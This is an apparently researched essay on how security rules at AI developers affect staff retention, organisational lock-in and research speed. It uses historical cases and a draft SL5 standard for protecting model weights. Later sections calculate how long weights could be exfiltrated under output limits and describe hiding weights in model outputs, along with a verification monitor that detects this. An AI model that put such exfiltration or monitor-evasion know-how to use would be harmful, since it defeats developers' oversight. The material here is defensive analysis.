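Google DeepMind's wider figures are harder to interpret. Zeki estimated that the company hired about 12 people for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. Current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons, including aggressive offers from competitors, frustration at Google's position in the race, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public. One former engineer said people who thought they had joined a research laboratory were suddenly asked to build products. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that several employees had publicly attributed their resignations to a deal that let the Pentagon use Google's technology.

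Zeki's ratio is also a poor measure of how many people leave, because it depends heavily on how fast a company is hiring. Anthropic hired 22 people for each departure in 2025, and its research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022. A company that grows by 152% in a year and loses 7% of its original staff hires about 23 people per departure. If it loses the same 7% but grows at Google DeepMind's rate of 27%, it hires only about five. Much of Anthropic's apparent advantage in keeping staff could therefore come from its growth.

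No public study isolates security as a cause of departures from an AI developer. A company could investigate this by introducing a new security rule in some teams several months before others, then comparing resignations and refused job offers. The comparison would need enough teams to distinguish the rule's effect from chance, and it would still miss people who never applied.

### Secretive employers that still recruit

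Anthropic's growth is good evidence that a developer can keep its most valuable methods secret and still attract researchers, including some who made their names through published science. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reported that John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Secrecy is also less of a disadvantage when competitors are secretive too, and Yao remarked that core research no longer appears in papers.

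Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, attracted researchers and billions of dollars while revealing almost nothing about its methods. Trading firms such as Renaissance Technologies and Jane Street have long hired mathematicians and physicists who must keep the firms' strategies secret. These employers pay exceptionally well and need relatively few people, so a developer with thousands of staff may find it harder to recruit under similar secrecy. Their success also doesn't show how many good candidates they lost because of the secrecy.

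Higher pay can make up for the loss of openness for at least some scientists. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), by the economist Scott Stern, compared the job offers that individual young biologists had received and found that employers that let their scientists publish tended to offer lower salaries. If AI researchers have similar preferences, a secretive developer can compensate many of them with money, and part of the cost of its secrecy is the kind that the asymmetry argument assumes. But this finding is an average, and people like Carlini may care much more about publishing than about pay.

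In China, restrictions have extended to researchers' private lives. According to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, DeepSeek's staff began surrendering their passports soon after the company released its R1 model, and by May 2026 the authorities had imposed travel limits on other private AI companies. Officials reportedly feared that researchers might leak technical information abroad, or that a foreign government might detain executives to gain leverage. Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* reports that the authorities choose whom to restrict by the importance of their work as well as their seniority.

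There are no public figures on how these travel limits affect recruitment. Low attrition would not prove that researchers accept them, because people without passports can't easily take a job abroad. The limits could still discourage Chinese researchers overseas from returning. Chinese companies have continued to release strong models, so any damage has not stopped their progress.

### What it takes to replace someone

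An ordinary departure is a modest loss. If a developer takes four months to fill a post, and the new researcher works at half the normal rate for the first six months, the developer loses seven months of one person's work. If strict rules cause three extra departures a year among 100 researchers, it loses 21 months of work out of 1,200, or less than 2%.

This calculation treats researchers as interchangeable, but developers clearly don't think they are. According to Axios, Google paid more than $2 billion to hire Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the design behind most language models, and part of his company's team. Google is unlikely to have paid that much for people it could replace in ten months. Shazeer left for OpenAI in June 2026.

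Prominent researchers may also take colleagues with them. Two other members of the AlphaFold team followed Jumper to Anthropic shortly after he left. By Zeki's count, 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors have left Google DeepMind. Security is not known to have caused any of these moves, but they illustrate how one resignation could lead to several.

### Dismissed scientists and bombed buildings

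The best long-term evidence on replacement comes from German universities. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents, so some departments lost many scientists and others none. During the Second World War, Allied bombs destroyed some departments' buildings. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the effects of these two losses. The dismissals give better evidence than ordinary departures would, because scientists often leave departments already in decline.

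Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, whereas losing 10% of its buildings and facilities reduced it by 0.05. If departments' output followed a bell curve, losing the scientists would move an average department from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd, and losing the buildings and facilities would move it to about the 48th. In the long run, the departments recovered from the bombing but not from the dismissals.

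A summary published by the London School of Economics adds that losing "star scientists" did the most harm. Good researchers attract other good researchers, so a department that loses its best people may also struggle to replace them. Money alone did not restore the departments that had lost their scientists, although it could replace a bombed building.

Waldinger's study seriously challenges the idea that a developer can recover everything with time and money, but the circumstances were extreme. The government had driven the dismissed scientists out of every German university at once, so a department could not hire them back or recruit similar people from neighbouring universities. An AI developer that loses a researcher to a competitor can recruit from that competitor. Research also now depends much more on expensive equipment, according to the LSE summary. A leading AI developer keeps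 its chips when a researcher leaves, and they may help it attract a successor.

### The China Initiative

The US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to counter economic espionage and ended it in early 2022 after complaints of racial profiling. It is a closer comparison for AI developers than the Nazi dismissals because most of the scientists it affected kept their jobs.

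Prosecutors brought 77 cases under the programme. They openly investigated about 150 academics and charged about two dozen, often for failing to disclose links with Chinese institutions. After the authorities arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021, his laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. Prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later, and Chen then turned from semiconductor research to fluid dynamics.

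Many scientists who had not been accused also changed what they did. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied 6,926 scientists in the United States who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013. It compared them with 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign co-authors all came from other countries. Before 2019, the rate at which scientists stopped publishing was the same in both groups. By the end of 2021, 92% of the first group were still publishing, compared with 95% of the second, a difference of about 200 people.

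Those who continued also suffered. On average, scientists with Chinese co-authors received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the comparison group. They were more likely to switch to new topics, and other researchers cited their work less. Switching topics helped some avoid losing funding, but it didn't help those in the most sensitive fields and gave little protection to early-career scientists or scientists of Asian descent.

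*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern among ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States. They became 8–11% less productive after 2016 and 10% more likely to stop publishing. Ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to start a doctorate in the United States, and many went to other English-speaking countries instead. Those who did come to the United States were 4% less likely to stay after graduating.

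If AI researchers reacted in the same way, a developer could lose more work from people who stayed but did less than from people who left. Suppose 3 of 100 researchers leave because of a policy and the other 97 become 8% less productive. The developer loses the work of three researchers through departures and the equivalent of nearly eight more among those who remain. Figures on hiring and resignations, such as Zeki's, would show only the loss from departures.

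The evidence is mixed. Flynn and colleagues cite Sim and Hong (2025), who found that highly skilled Chinese immigrants in private companies worked harder as tensions grew, possibly because they felt they had to prove their loyalty or protect their jobs. Most AI researchers also work in private companies, so this result may be more relevant to them than the decline in universities. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) reports that China's international collaborations declined in fields such as psychology and nursing, but not in computer science, physics or engineering, where security pressure was strongest.

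The effects of the China Initiative are also hard to separate from those of other events at the time. Flynn and colleagues found that many of the changes began around 2016, two years before the programme. They attribute the changes mainly to a sense of hostility, since people the government was unlikely to investigate, such as ethnically Chinese scientists from third countries, were also affected. The number of Chinese applicants and new students also fell more at universities in Republican-leaning states.

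China was meanwhile becoming a more attractive place to work. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *Reverse Brain Drain?* reports that departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose by 75% after the Initiative began, and that two-thirds of those who left went to China. But a study cited in Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* found that the number of ethnically Chinese scientists returning to China from all countries rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, an average of about 24% a year. At that rate, the number would rise by 75% in less than three years without any new policy. The two studies counted different groups, so the comparison is rough, but the Initiative probably caused only part of the increase in departures.

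### Whether the effects faded after 2022

If scientists had reacted only to the programme, they should have started to return to normal once it ended, but no study has properly tested whether they did. Flynn and colleagues used data on students who started doctorates up to 2019. A study of 102,000 American medical and life scientists covered only the years to 2020, according to *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?* from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions. Li and colleagues followed their scientists until 2023 and found a sustained decline in citations, but they did not test separately for a recovery after the programme ended.

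People who studied the China Initiative expected any recovery to be slow. Junming Huang, who co-authored a survey of Chinese scientists in the United States, told Physics World that their attitudes had taken a year to change after the Initiative began and would take longer to change now that it had ended (*Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome*). In that survey, 61% had considered leaving the country and 45% avoided applying for federal grants. South China Morning Post's *Axed China Initiative's racial profiling legacy haunts scientists in US* quoted another researcher, Jenny Lee, as saying that universities were behaving as if the Initiative were still in effect.

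Scientists also had reason to think that the programme might return. Chemistry World's *Bid to resurrect US government's controversial 'China Initiative' fails* reported that members of Congress tried to revive it almost four years after it ended, and gave up only after strong opposition from universities and Asian American groups. A developer that lifts an unpopular rule could face the same distrust. Researchers who expect it to reimpose the rule after the next scare have little reason to come back or to resume a topic they abandoned.

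The most direct evidence about AI is more reassuring. Times Higher Education cites research by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 of them still did, though they could easily have found work in China. Ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities and three to other countries. That is an average loss of about 2.3% a year over a period that included the second half of the Initiative and its aftermath. There is no matching figure for researchers of other origins, and leading researchers may have felt safer than their junior colleagues.

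### How far ordinary security rules compare

The losses in these historical studies are probably much larger than those an approval queue would cause. The Nazi government dismissed scientists from their posts, and they often had to flee the country. Scientists whom American prosecutors charged faced legal bills and possibly prison, even if a court never convicted them. A researcher who waits two hours for access to a model loses only that time, and she can resign and continue her career elsewhere if she finds the waiting unbearable.

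Rules based on nationality resemble the China Initiative more closely. In June 2026, an American order kept even Anthropic's own foreign staff away from the company's newest models. It lasted only 18 days, but a permanent rule could make people doubt they have a future at the company. If Flynn and colleagues are right about perceived hostility, that doubt could spread to people the rule doesn't cover, and a developer that bars Chinese citizens from its best models might also lose Americans with Chinese names.

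Such a rule may still improve security. China has engaged in significant corporate espionage in the United States, as Flynn and colleagues note. Its government can also put pressure on citizens with family at home. But a developer can address much of that risk by vetting people according to what they can access. Suppose that 50 of its 1,000 researchers need to handle the weights of its most capable model directly. Strict background checks for those 50 would leave the other 950 largely unaffected, and anyone who failed or refused a check could move to another project without leaving the company. Protecting algorithmic insights this way would be much harder, because most of the 1,000 need some of those insights to do their jobs.

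## Whether a restrictive culture outlasts its reasons

A developer can keep all its researchers and still not recover from excessive security, because it may never lift the rules, or its staff may keep working as if the rules still applied. People often call this path dependence. Strictly, the term covers only some of the reasons old rules survive, the ones that would make excessive security hardest to undo.

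### What path dependence means

In *Organizational Path Dependence*, Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009) complained that management researchers mostly used "path dependence" as a metaphor. They defined it as a rigid, potentially inefficient pattern of action that results from the unintended consequences of earlier decisions and from positive feedback, in which each repetition of a choice makes the next more attractive.

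Sydow and colleagues describe three phases. At first an organisation has many options, though its history already narrows them. Then a decision sets off the feedback, and the options shrink. In the last phase, lock-in, the organisation repeats the pattern even when a better one is available. The classic example is the QWERTY keyboard, which has survived for over a century despite more efficient designs. Lock-in is rarely so complete inside a company, where a manager can order a change. They compare it to a corridor that leaves some room to move.

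A rule can persist out of habit even if nothing makes it harder to remove. It is path dependent only if removing it gets harder the longer it stays in place. Suppose an approval rule takes up 100 hours of researchers' time a month, and returning to the old way of working would take 500 hours of reorganisation. If that figure never changes, lifting the rule would save enough time to make up for the reorganisation in five months. But if teams keep building software and procedures around the rule, the figure might grow by 100 hours a month. After two years it would be 2,900 hours, which would take 29 months to recover.

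Sunk cost also differs from path dependence. Suppose a developer has spent $20 million on a secure building that costs $2 million a year to run, and another arrangement would give the same protection for $1 million. The $20 million is gone either way, so it is no reason to keep the building. Sydow and colleagues point out that if past spending were enough to create path dependence, every investment would create it. They also exclude cases where managers persist with a failing project to save face, because a path-dependent practice works well at first. A rule that was sensible during a real threat and later lost its purpose would fit their definition better than one that never made sense.

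### How excess security could entrench itself

The most obvious obstacle to lifting a rule is that managers get blamed for a theft that follows, but not for discoveries that the rule prevented. Suppose a rule keeps the yearly chance of theft at 1%, and lifting it would raise the chance to 1.1%. If a theft occurred after a manager lifted the rule, the odds would be ten to one that it would have happened anyway, but the manager could not prove it.

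This pressure is as strong in the first year as in the tenth, so by itself it produces inertia rather than path dependence. It becomes self-reinforcing if people treat each year without a known theft as further proof that the rule works.

Developers also acquire staff, software and buildings for security. A guarded building makes a ban on remote work easier to enforce, and the ban makes the building more useful, so removing either one weakens the other. The people who run security have jobs and budgets to defend, but they may also be the first to notice which rules are useless, so they could either prolong the restrictions or help to remove them.

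When dissatisfied staff leave, the developer loses the people most likely to ask for change. Suppose 50 of 100 researchers dislike the rules, 30% of the remaining critics leave each year, and every replacement accepts the rules. After three years, only about 17 critics remain.

Newcomers may not know that the company ever worked differently. If a research staff grows by 152% a year, as Anthropic's has, the people who joined before a new rule make up at most 16% of it two years later, even if none of them leaves. But rapid growth could also help a company become less restrictive, if it hires people used to working openly.

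Distrust can be self-confirming too. Sydow and colleagues cite the management theorist Douglas McGregor, who described managers who assume employees are lazy and impose tight controls. The employees become passive, which seems to prove the managers right. A security team that answers every workaround with a stricter rule could provoke more workarounds in the same way.

All of this is plausible, but no one seems to have studied it at an AI developer. Sydow and colleagues would accept a claim of path dependence only with evidence of a better alternative that the organisation can't adopt, and of the feedback that prevents the change. Few accounts of stubborn bureaucracies would meet that standard.

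### What happened when young firms changed their model

The most useful measurements come from Silicon Valley in the 1990s. In *Labor Pains* (2001), Baron, Hannan and Burton asked the founders of young technology companies how they had first planned to organise the companies, and the current chief executives how they organised them now. They classified the answers by what kept employees at the company, how managers controlled the work, and how the company chose recruits.

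The most common founding model, called "engineering", relied on interesting work, control by colleagues and hiring for specific skills. The "bureaucracy" model differed only in controlling work through formal procedures. A developer that replaced informal trust with approvals and compartmentalized information would be moving roughly from the first model to the second.

Baron and colleagues had turnover figures from 101 companies for 1991 to 1995, averaging 13% a year. Their simplest equation predicts that about 7% of staff left each year at companies that had kept their founder's model, about 11% where one of its three elements had changed, and about 21% where all three had. The paper gives the gap between no changes and three as only 3.92 percentage points, because the equation predicts the square root of turnover and they squared the difference between the roots instead of squaring each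 root first. Changes to the model were still associated with higher turnover after they accounted for company age, size, stock market listing and changes of chief executive.

Most of the extra departures seem to have been long-serving employees. For each element that had changed, the share of staff with at least five years' service was about 4.6 percentage points lower, even after accounting for recent turnover. These employees would remember how to work under the old model if the company wanted to return to it.

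A later study, *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006), found that changing the employment model destabilised young companies more than replacing a founding chief executive with an outsider. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007), summarising the study, reported that a new leader alone did not significantly raise a company's risk of failure. So an AI developer might survive a change of leadership more easily than a change in how it treats its staff.

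Tightening looked more disruptive than loosening. Companies that switched to bureaucracy from the engineering model, or from no clear model, had significantly higher turnover than companies that had always been bureaucracies. The only company that went from bureaucracy to engineering had unusually low turnover. If that were typical, a developer could relax its rules without a second wave of departures, but one company isn't enough to show that it is. Low turnover after loosening also would not bring back the people who left during the tightening.

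Baron and colleagues were surprised to find that companies founded as bureaucracies and still run that way retained their staff well. They suggest that the founders had planned for growth and hired people who were comfortable with formal systems. One founder's first task as chief executive was to write an employee handbook. The finding favours adopting strict security before a company has hired hundreds of people who expect something else, but it is too late for the leading AI developers to do that.

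Baron and colleagues could not date the changes, so high turnover may have prompted some of them, and founders described their intentions from memory years later. Many security measures, such as logging in with a hardware key, also leave the employment model unchanged. But if the association is causal, a company of 1,000 that moved from control by colleagues to formal control would lose about 40 more people a year.

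The figures also count against the strongest claims about lock-in. More than half of the companies had changed at least one element of the founding model, even though changing was expensive and the typical company was only six years old.

### Polygraph tests at the weapons laboratories

The US Department of Energy owns Los Alamos and two other nuclear weapons laboratories. In March 1999, after intelligence suggested that China had stolen weapons secrets, the department began its first polygraph screening, which tests people who are not suspected of a particular offence. A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while a person answers questions.

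The Department of Energy's polygraph programme grew quickly (Cumming 2007, *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*). It began with about 800 people, and in August 1999 the department proposed testing 3,000. Congress then made screening compulsory and extended it to 13,000. In December the Energy Secretary, Bill Richardson, announced that testing 800 would be enough, but Congress expanded the programme again the following year. At one point the department estimated that it covered more than 20,000 employees.

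In October 2002 a National Academy of Sciences review concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate for screening employees. Supporters put their accuracy at 80–90%. If the test were 90% accurate for both spies and loyal employees, and 10 of 20,000 employees were spies, it would catch nine spies and wrongly flag 1,999 loyal people. But the review accepted that screening might deter spies and prompt confessions, so the tests may have had some value despite unreliable results.

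The Department of Energy nevertheless proposed in April 2003 to keep its polygraph screening programme. The Secretary's reasons, quoted in the department's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006), were the fighting in Iraq and the war on terror. Most of the public comments were critical, and managers at the weapons laboratories worried about morale and recruitment. In 2005 the department proposed compulsory screening again, this time for people with regular access to its most sensitive information. Only one commenter supported the proposal's reliance on the polygraph.

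General screening ended on 30 October 2006, more than seven and a half years after it began and four years after the scientific review. The review was a major reason it ended, because Congress had ordered the department to take the findings into account. Employees also objected to the screening and some members of Congress criticized it, which added to the pressure.

The department kept random tests, tests after specific incidents, and tests for people who had unexplained foreign ties or whose assignments required testing. The number of people subject to testing fell to between 2,000 and 2,500, still about three times as many as Richardson had thought necessary.

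The rule outlasted the evidence for it, but that does not make it path-dependent. Congress had required the polygraph tests by law, so Richardson could not shrink the programme on his own authority, and the department later concluded that the law did not let it abandon polygraphs entirely. Fear of blame may have influenced legislators, but there is no direct evidence of that, or that earlier tests created demand for more. The people who felt the burden lacked the power to remove it. An AI company would not have this problem unless a government imposed its rules.

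### MIRI's policy of not publishing

In its *2018 Update*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies how to keep advanced AI safe, announced a voluntary policy of secrecy. Most of its new results would stay inside the institute unless someone decided to release them, usually because publication would help safety in a specific way.

MIRI expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit researchers, attract donations, collaborate, and get useful criticism from outsiders, but predicted that it would make its research significantly faster overall. Its researchers had been avoiding ideas that might help others build dangerous AI, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed not to share anything. Writing for outsiders also took time. Unlike compartmentalisation, the policy was meant to let people inside the institute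 talk more freely.

The policy rested on a version of the asymmetry argument. MIRI could publish a result later, but could never withdraw it after publication. MIRI acknowledged that waiting would give others less time to build on the result and that they might waste effort discovering it independently.

In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of MIRI's leaders, wrote that the research effort begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and that he and the founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the institute's chief executive, Malo, quotes this verdict and explains that in 2023 MIRI turned towards influencing policy and speaking candidly to the public. Secrecy had been central to MIRI's strategy for about two years when its leaders lost confidence in the research, and for at most about five when public communication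 became a priority.

MIRI does not seem to have announced an end to the policy. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee said that MIRI had adopted it "years ago", but that people overestimated how much work MIRI had withheld for fear of speeding up AI. The policy may therefore still apply to some research but matter much less now that MIRI spends more of its effort on persuading the public.

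MIRI also let at least one researcher publish by default because he considered collaboration with outsiders essential. That exception and the change of strategy within five years are evidence against lock-in. But MIRI is small, and its leaders changed course because they had lost faith in the research, not because they had judged the secrecy excessive. It is unknown whether the predicted speed-up came. Criticism from outsiders in 2019 could have changed the research while it was under way, and publishing the work now would be too late for that.

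### Security rules that AI developers have loosened

There seems to be no public account of a leading AI developer lifting an internal security rule because it had proved excessive. This is weak evidence that developers never do so, since a company has little reason to announce that it has loosened its security. Managers can also relax a rule quietly by granting more exceptions.

The nearest public example is from May 2025, when Anthropic revised its security standard for models like Claude Opus 4 about a week before releasing that model. The new version no longer required protection against employees with access to systems that process the model weights. Insiders were among the threats that most worried RAND's experts, so the change looks more like Anthropic fitting its standard to what it could achieve by the launch than removing a needless precaution.

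If that reading is right, competition can weaken security even where blame and habit would otherwise preserve it. The clauses that let developers do less if their competitors do less would have the same effect. A company under that pressure may drop useful measures as readily as useless ones.

### Lax cultures persist too

Sydow and colleagues identify four kinds of feedback inside organisations, and each could preserve weak security as easily as excessive security.

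| Feedback | In a strict company | In a lax company |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination: a practice works better when more people follow it | Every team sends requests through the same approval system | Every team expects to open every other team's files |
| Complementarity: practices are worth more together | A guarded building makes a ban on remote work easier to enforce | Shared code makes outside coding assistants more useful |
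| Learning: practice makes a method cheaper | Staff get quick at completing access requests | Staff get quick with tools that strict security would forbid |
| Expectations: people do what they expect others to do | Teams add checks because other teams have them | Companies skip precautions because competitors skip them |

Sydow and colleagues say the learning effects are the hardest to reverse, because skills do not transfer easily and a new method may need a subsidy until people become good at it. Coordination is easier to change if everyone is confident that everyone else will switch. A chief executive can provide some of that confidence by ordering the change, though Sydow and colleagues doubt that orders alone are usually enough.

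The safety researcher who described the burdens of strict security in 2025 also explained why companies that start without it struggle to add it later. AI researchers depend on many pieces of outside software, some maintained by individuals in their spare time. A developer could write its own replacements, but it would need many more engineers, any of whom might insert a flaw. Accidental flaws would also take longer to find because fewer people would use the new tools. If the security team introduced a top-level system overnight, staff would flood it with requests for exceptions. The researcher also described gossip about confidential work as a popular pastime in the industry, which software changes won't stop. The researcher expected leading developers to need at least several years to reach security comparable to SL5.

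The Department of Energy has had lax security as well as excessive security. Congressional auditors, intelligence agencies and its own experts had accused it of neglecting counterintelligence since its foundation in 1977, according to Cumming, but the fundamental restructuring came only in 1998. The lax culture therefore lasted about 21 years, nearly three times as long as general polygraph screening.

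The comparison is useful because it involves the same department and many of the same laboratories. It is not quite fair, because the polygraph programme was a single rule, which should be easier to remove than a whole culture of laxness. Other restrictions at the laboratories continued after 2006.

Culture may also help explain why AI developers' security has advanced so little since May 2025, though some of the technology for higher security levels was not ready and each company had reason not to slow down alone.

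### Which error is harder to leave

A manager can cancel an approval rule in a day, but building a secure network or retraining a thousand people takes much longer. The Stanford study associates moves towards formal control with more departures, but offers no evidence that the same is true of moves away from it. The Department of Energy took much longer to correct lax security than excessive security. None of this evidence is strong, but it all suggests that a lax culture is harder to leave by choice than a restrictive one.

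One advantage of lax security is that a discovered theft makes the mistake obvious. The department had resisted years of criticism, but it reorganised its counterintelligence soon after the evidence about China emerged. Excessive security produces no comparable event. However, a theft makes the mistake obvious only after doing great harm, and it may also cause an overreaction, as the rapid growth of polygraph screening after 1999 suggests.

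How long each mistake lasts can matter more than how much harm it does in a month. If a developer adopts unnecessary rules that slow its research by 10% and lifts them after a year, it ends up 1.2 months behind. If the rules last as long as general polygraph screening did, it ends up about nine months behind, which is more than the six-month lead in the earlier example. If a developer is instead too lax and takes three years to tighten its security, with a 10% chance of theft each year, the chance of at least one theft in that time is about 27%.

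With those numbers, erring towards strictness is easy to defend if the developer can correct itself within a year, and much harder if it needs seven. A company that controls its own rules can change them quickly, and competitors close behind give it a motive to do so. If the rules are written into law, the company may have to wait for the legislature, as the weapons laboratories did.

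## Security that can be switched on and off

Much of the lasting damage in the cases so far came from particular kinds of security, such as rules that stopped people sharing what they knew or drove them to leave. Supporters of strict security can reply that a developer should choose measures that do little lasting damage, and prepare them in advance so that it can turn them on when the threat justifies them and off when it doesn't. Supporters who argue this way concede that some damage is hard to recover from, but they think a developer can avoid it.

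### What each measure leaves behind

| Measure | When the developer lifts it | What it can't get back |
|---|---|---|
| Secure buildings and special hardware | It can keep using them or sell them | Part of the money |
| Network isolation and limits on outgoing data | Files can move freely the same day | The time lost while the limits applied |
| Compartmentalisation | Colleagues can read each other's results | Work nobody started because they didn't know about those results |
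| Vetting and travel limits | Staff can travel, and recruits skip the checks | People who left or never applied |

The first two kinds of measure waste little besides time and money. A shielded data centre can still run AI models after the threat has passed, so if the shielding added 10% to a $10 billion building, the developer has wasted at most $1 billion. In the historical cases, the other two kinds caused the longest-lasting losses, such as the follow-on inventions that wartime secrecy prevented.

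How a developer applies a measure also affects how much can be recovered later. If teams in separate compartments write down their results, including failed experiments, others can read them once the compartments open, and only the missed conversations are permanently lost.

Some measures even leave a benefit after they are removed. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced preliminary limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the limits forced the company to work out how data was leaving its internal systems, which made it better at detecting attacks. It would keep that knowledge if it removed the limits.

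### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that began in March 2025, has produced the most detailed plan for security that a developer can activate when needed. Its small core team works with about 100 specialists from AI developers, government and data-centre companies. Its goal is that by 2028 or 2029, leading developers will be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

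That target has varied. The Institute for Security and Technology gives three to six months on one undated page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, and one to three months on another, *Lisa Thiergart*. Even six months would be fast for security on this scale, but it is as long as the whole lead in the earlier example, so a developer that waits for evidence of an attack could be too late.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the task force's first draft, published in March 2026. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Chip makers have to design security features into a chip before they manufacture it, so a developer that asks for them afterwards must wait for a later generation of chips.

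The design's outer layer is a network with no connection to the internet, where researchers write code and AI agents run experiments. Offices in different cities can join it through encrypted links. The inner layer consists of "Weight Enclaves", which hold the models that the developer has decided need SL5 protection. The developer trains, runs and examines those models there, on computers that run only code it has tested and digitally signed. Hardware limits how much data can leave each enclave, even if an attacker has taken over the software inside.

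The strictest technical rules therefore apply to the smallest area. In the outer network, agents can run untested code on confined machines, so most new ideas would not have to wait for approval.

### Why a limit on outgoing data can work

The limit relies on model weights being far larger than text. A model with two trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 4,000 gigabytes. A word takes about six bytes, so 500 researchers who each receive 100,000 words a day need only about 0.3 gigabytes a day between them.

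Suppose the developer sets the limit at exactly what its legitimate work requires, and a thief manages to use all of it.

| Legitimate output | Gigabytes a day | Time to steal the model |
|---|---|---|
| 500 researchers receive 100,000 words each | 0.3 | About 37 years |
| 10,000 AI agents receive 750,000 words each | About 45 | About 3 months |
| The same agents, with the text compressed to a tenth | About 4.5 | About 2.4 years |
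| A public service | 1,000 | 4 days |

The compression in the third row is realistic. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that the common program gzip shrinks most text to about a third of its size, and that methods using a language model to predict the next word shrink text such as Wikipedia to about a tenth. Weights are generally harder to compress, so a developer that compresses text can tighten the limit without reducing the amount of text that gets through.

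These times are optimistic for the thief because a theft at that speed would stop any legitimate work from getting out, and staff would soon notice. But a thief might also accept a less precise copy. Storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen would cut all the times to a quarter, so the theft would take about three weeks with 10,000 agents and no text compression. Rinberg and colleagues also point to research on making weights even more compressible.

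Thiergart and colleagues leave each developer to set the limit according to the size of its model and the attackers it expects. They acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the output the developer needs. They also suggest ways to send out less data, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave. Removing it could make the model harder to monitor, unless the monitoring happens inside the enclave.

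### What the enclave costs

The largest cost may be lost sales. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said it was an open question whether a developer could keep running models for users at SL5 at all. Under the draft, the network has no outside connections, so customers cannot use a model that exists only there. Thiergart and colleagues expect this restriction to matter less once a developer's best models are worth more for automating its own research than for sale. Until then, the developer would have to rely on revenue from weaker models while competitors sold their best ones. Lifting the restriction would let the developer sell its best model, but would not necessarily bring back customers who had signed contracts elsewhere.

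Researchers are looking for compromises between isolation and public access. Rinberg and colleagues had a small model, Claude Haiku, send ten yes-or-no questions about a problem to a larger one, Claude Opus. Haiku then solved some of the problems that Opus could solve and it previously could not: 23–72% on easier tests and 7–38% on harder ones. However, Haiku did nearly as well when it answered its own questions. Opus's answers added at most about nine percentage points on any test, even though the researchers had given Opus the correct solutions. Ten yes-or-no answers are therefore a poor substitute for access to the stronger model.

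A more promising approach leaves the public service running but checks its output. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider an attacker who hides pieces of the weights in ordinary answers. A separate computer recalculates which words the model should have produced and flags deviations. For a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, they estimate that this check would increase the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. They tested models with at most 30 billion weights, far fewer than the two trillion in the example above.

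The limits would affect interpretability researchers most. A model with 100 layers might produce 16,000 two-byte numbers in each layer for every token. A complete record for 10,000 tokens, or about 7,500 words, would then take up 32 gigabytes, which is most of a day's allowance for all 10,000 agents. The researchers could study the records inside the enclave instead, but the draft bans interactive coding there. Each time they changed a line of code after seeing a result, the new version would need testing and a signature before they could run it.

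Training across several sites may become impossible. Each enclave must be in a single building, and any transfer above the limit must travel on encrypted drives. Sites that train a model together normally exchange frequent updates, each of which can be as large as the model. At 45 gigabytes a day, one four-terabyte update would take about three months to send. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of training might work with a daily exchange of drives, and ask whether anyone can make long-distance links secure enough to avoid exchanging drives.

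A developer whose chips are spread over three sites could therefore train its largest model on only a third of them. It could use all of them again as soon as it lifted the rule, but it would already have lost months by training a smaller model. If it had moved its chips to one site to comply, it would also have paid for the move.

The draft is demanding for staff too. They can use the network only from shielded rooms without wireless devices, cameras or microphones, and anyone below the highest of five vetting levels needs an escort there. Read literally, this means nearly every researcher would need the highest level, which the draft otherwise reserves for custodians of the weights. Unless the task force corrects this in a later version, the rule would extend top-level vetting, the least reversible kind of measure, well beyond the few people who handle the weights.

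### Protecting weights and letting some ideas leak

Brundage's narrower goal is to protect the weights of the most capable models while letting many ideas leak. This would avoid most of the compartments and staff restrictions that cause lasting losses. In his sketch, several people must approve any transfer of weights out of a data centre, and its cables can carry only certain kinds of messages, up to a daily limit. Anything else triggers a review. A developer can make these rules stricter or looser for each model, which he compares to turning a knob between security and convenience.

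Brundage argues that leaked ideas do limited damage because governments can control the chips needed to use them more easily than they can control conversations. He would still protect some ideas for a time.

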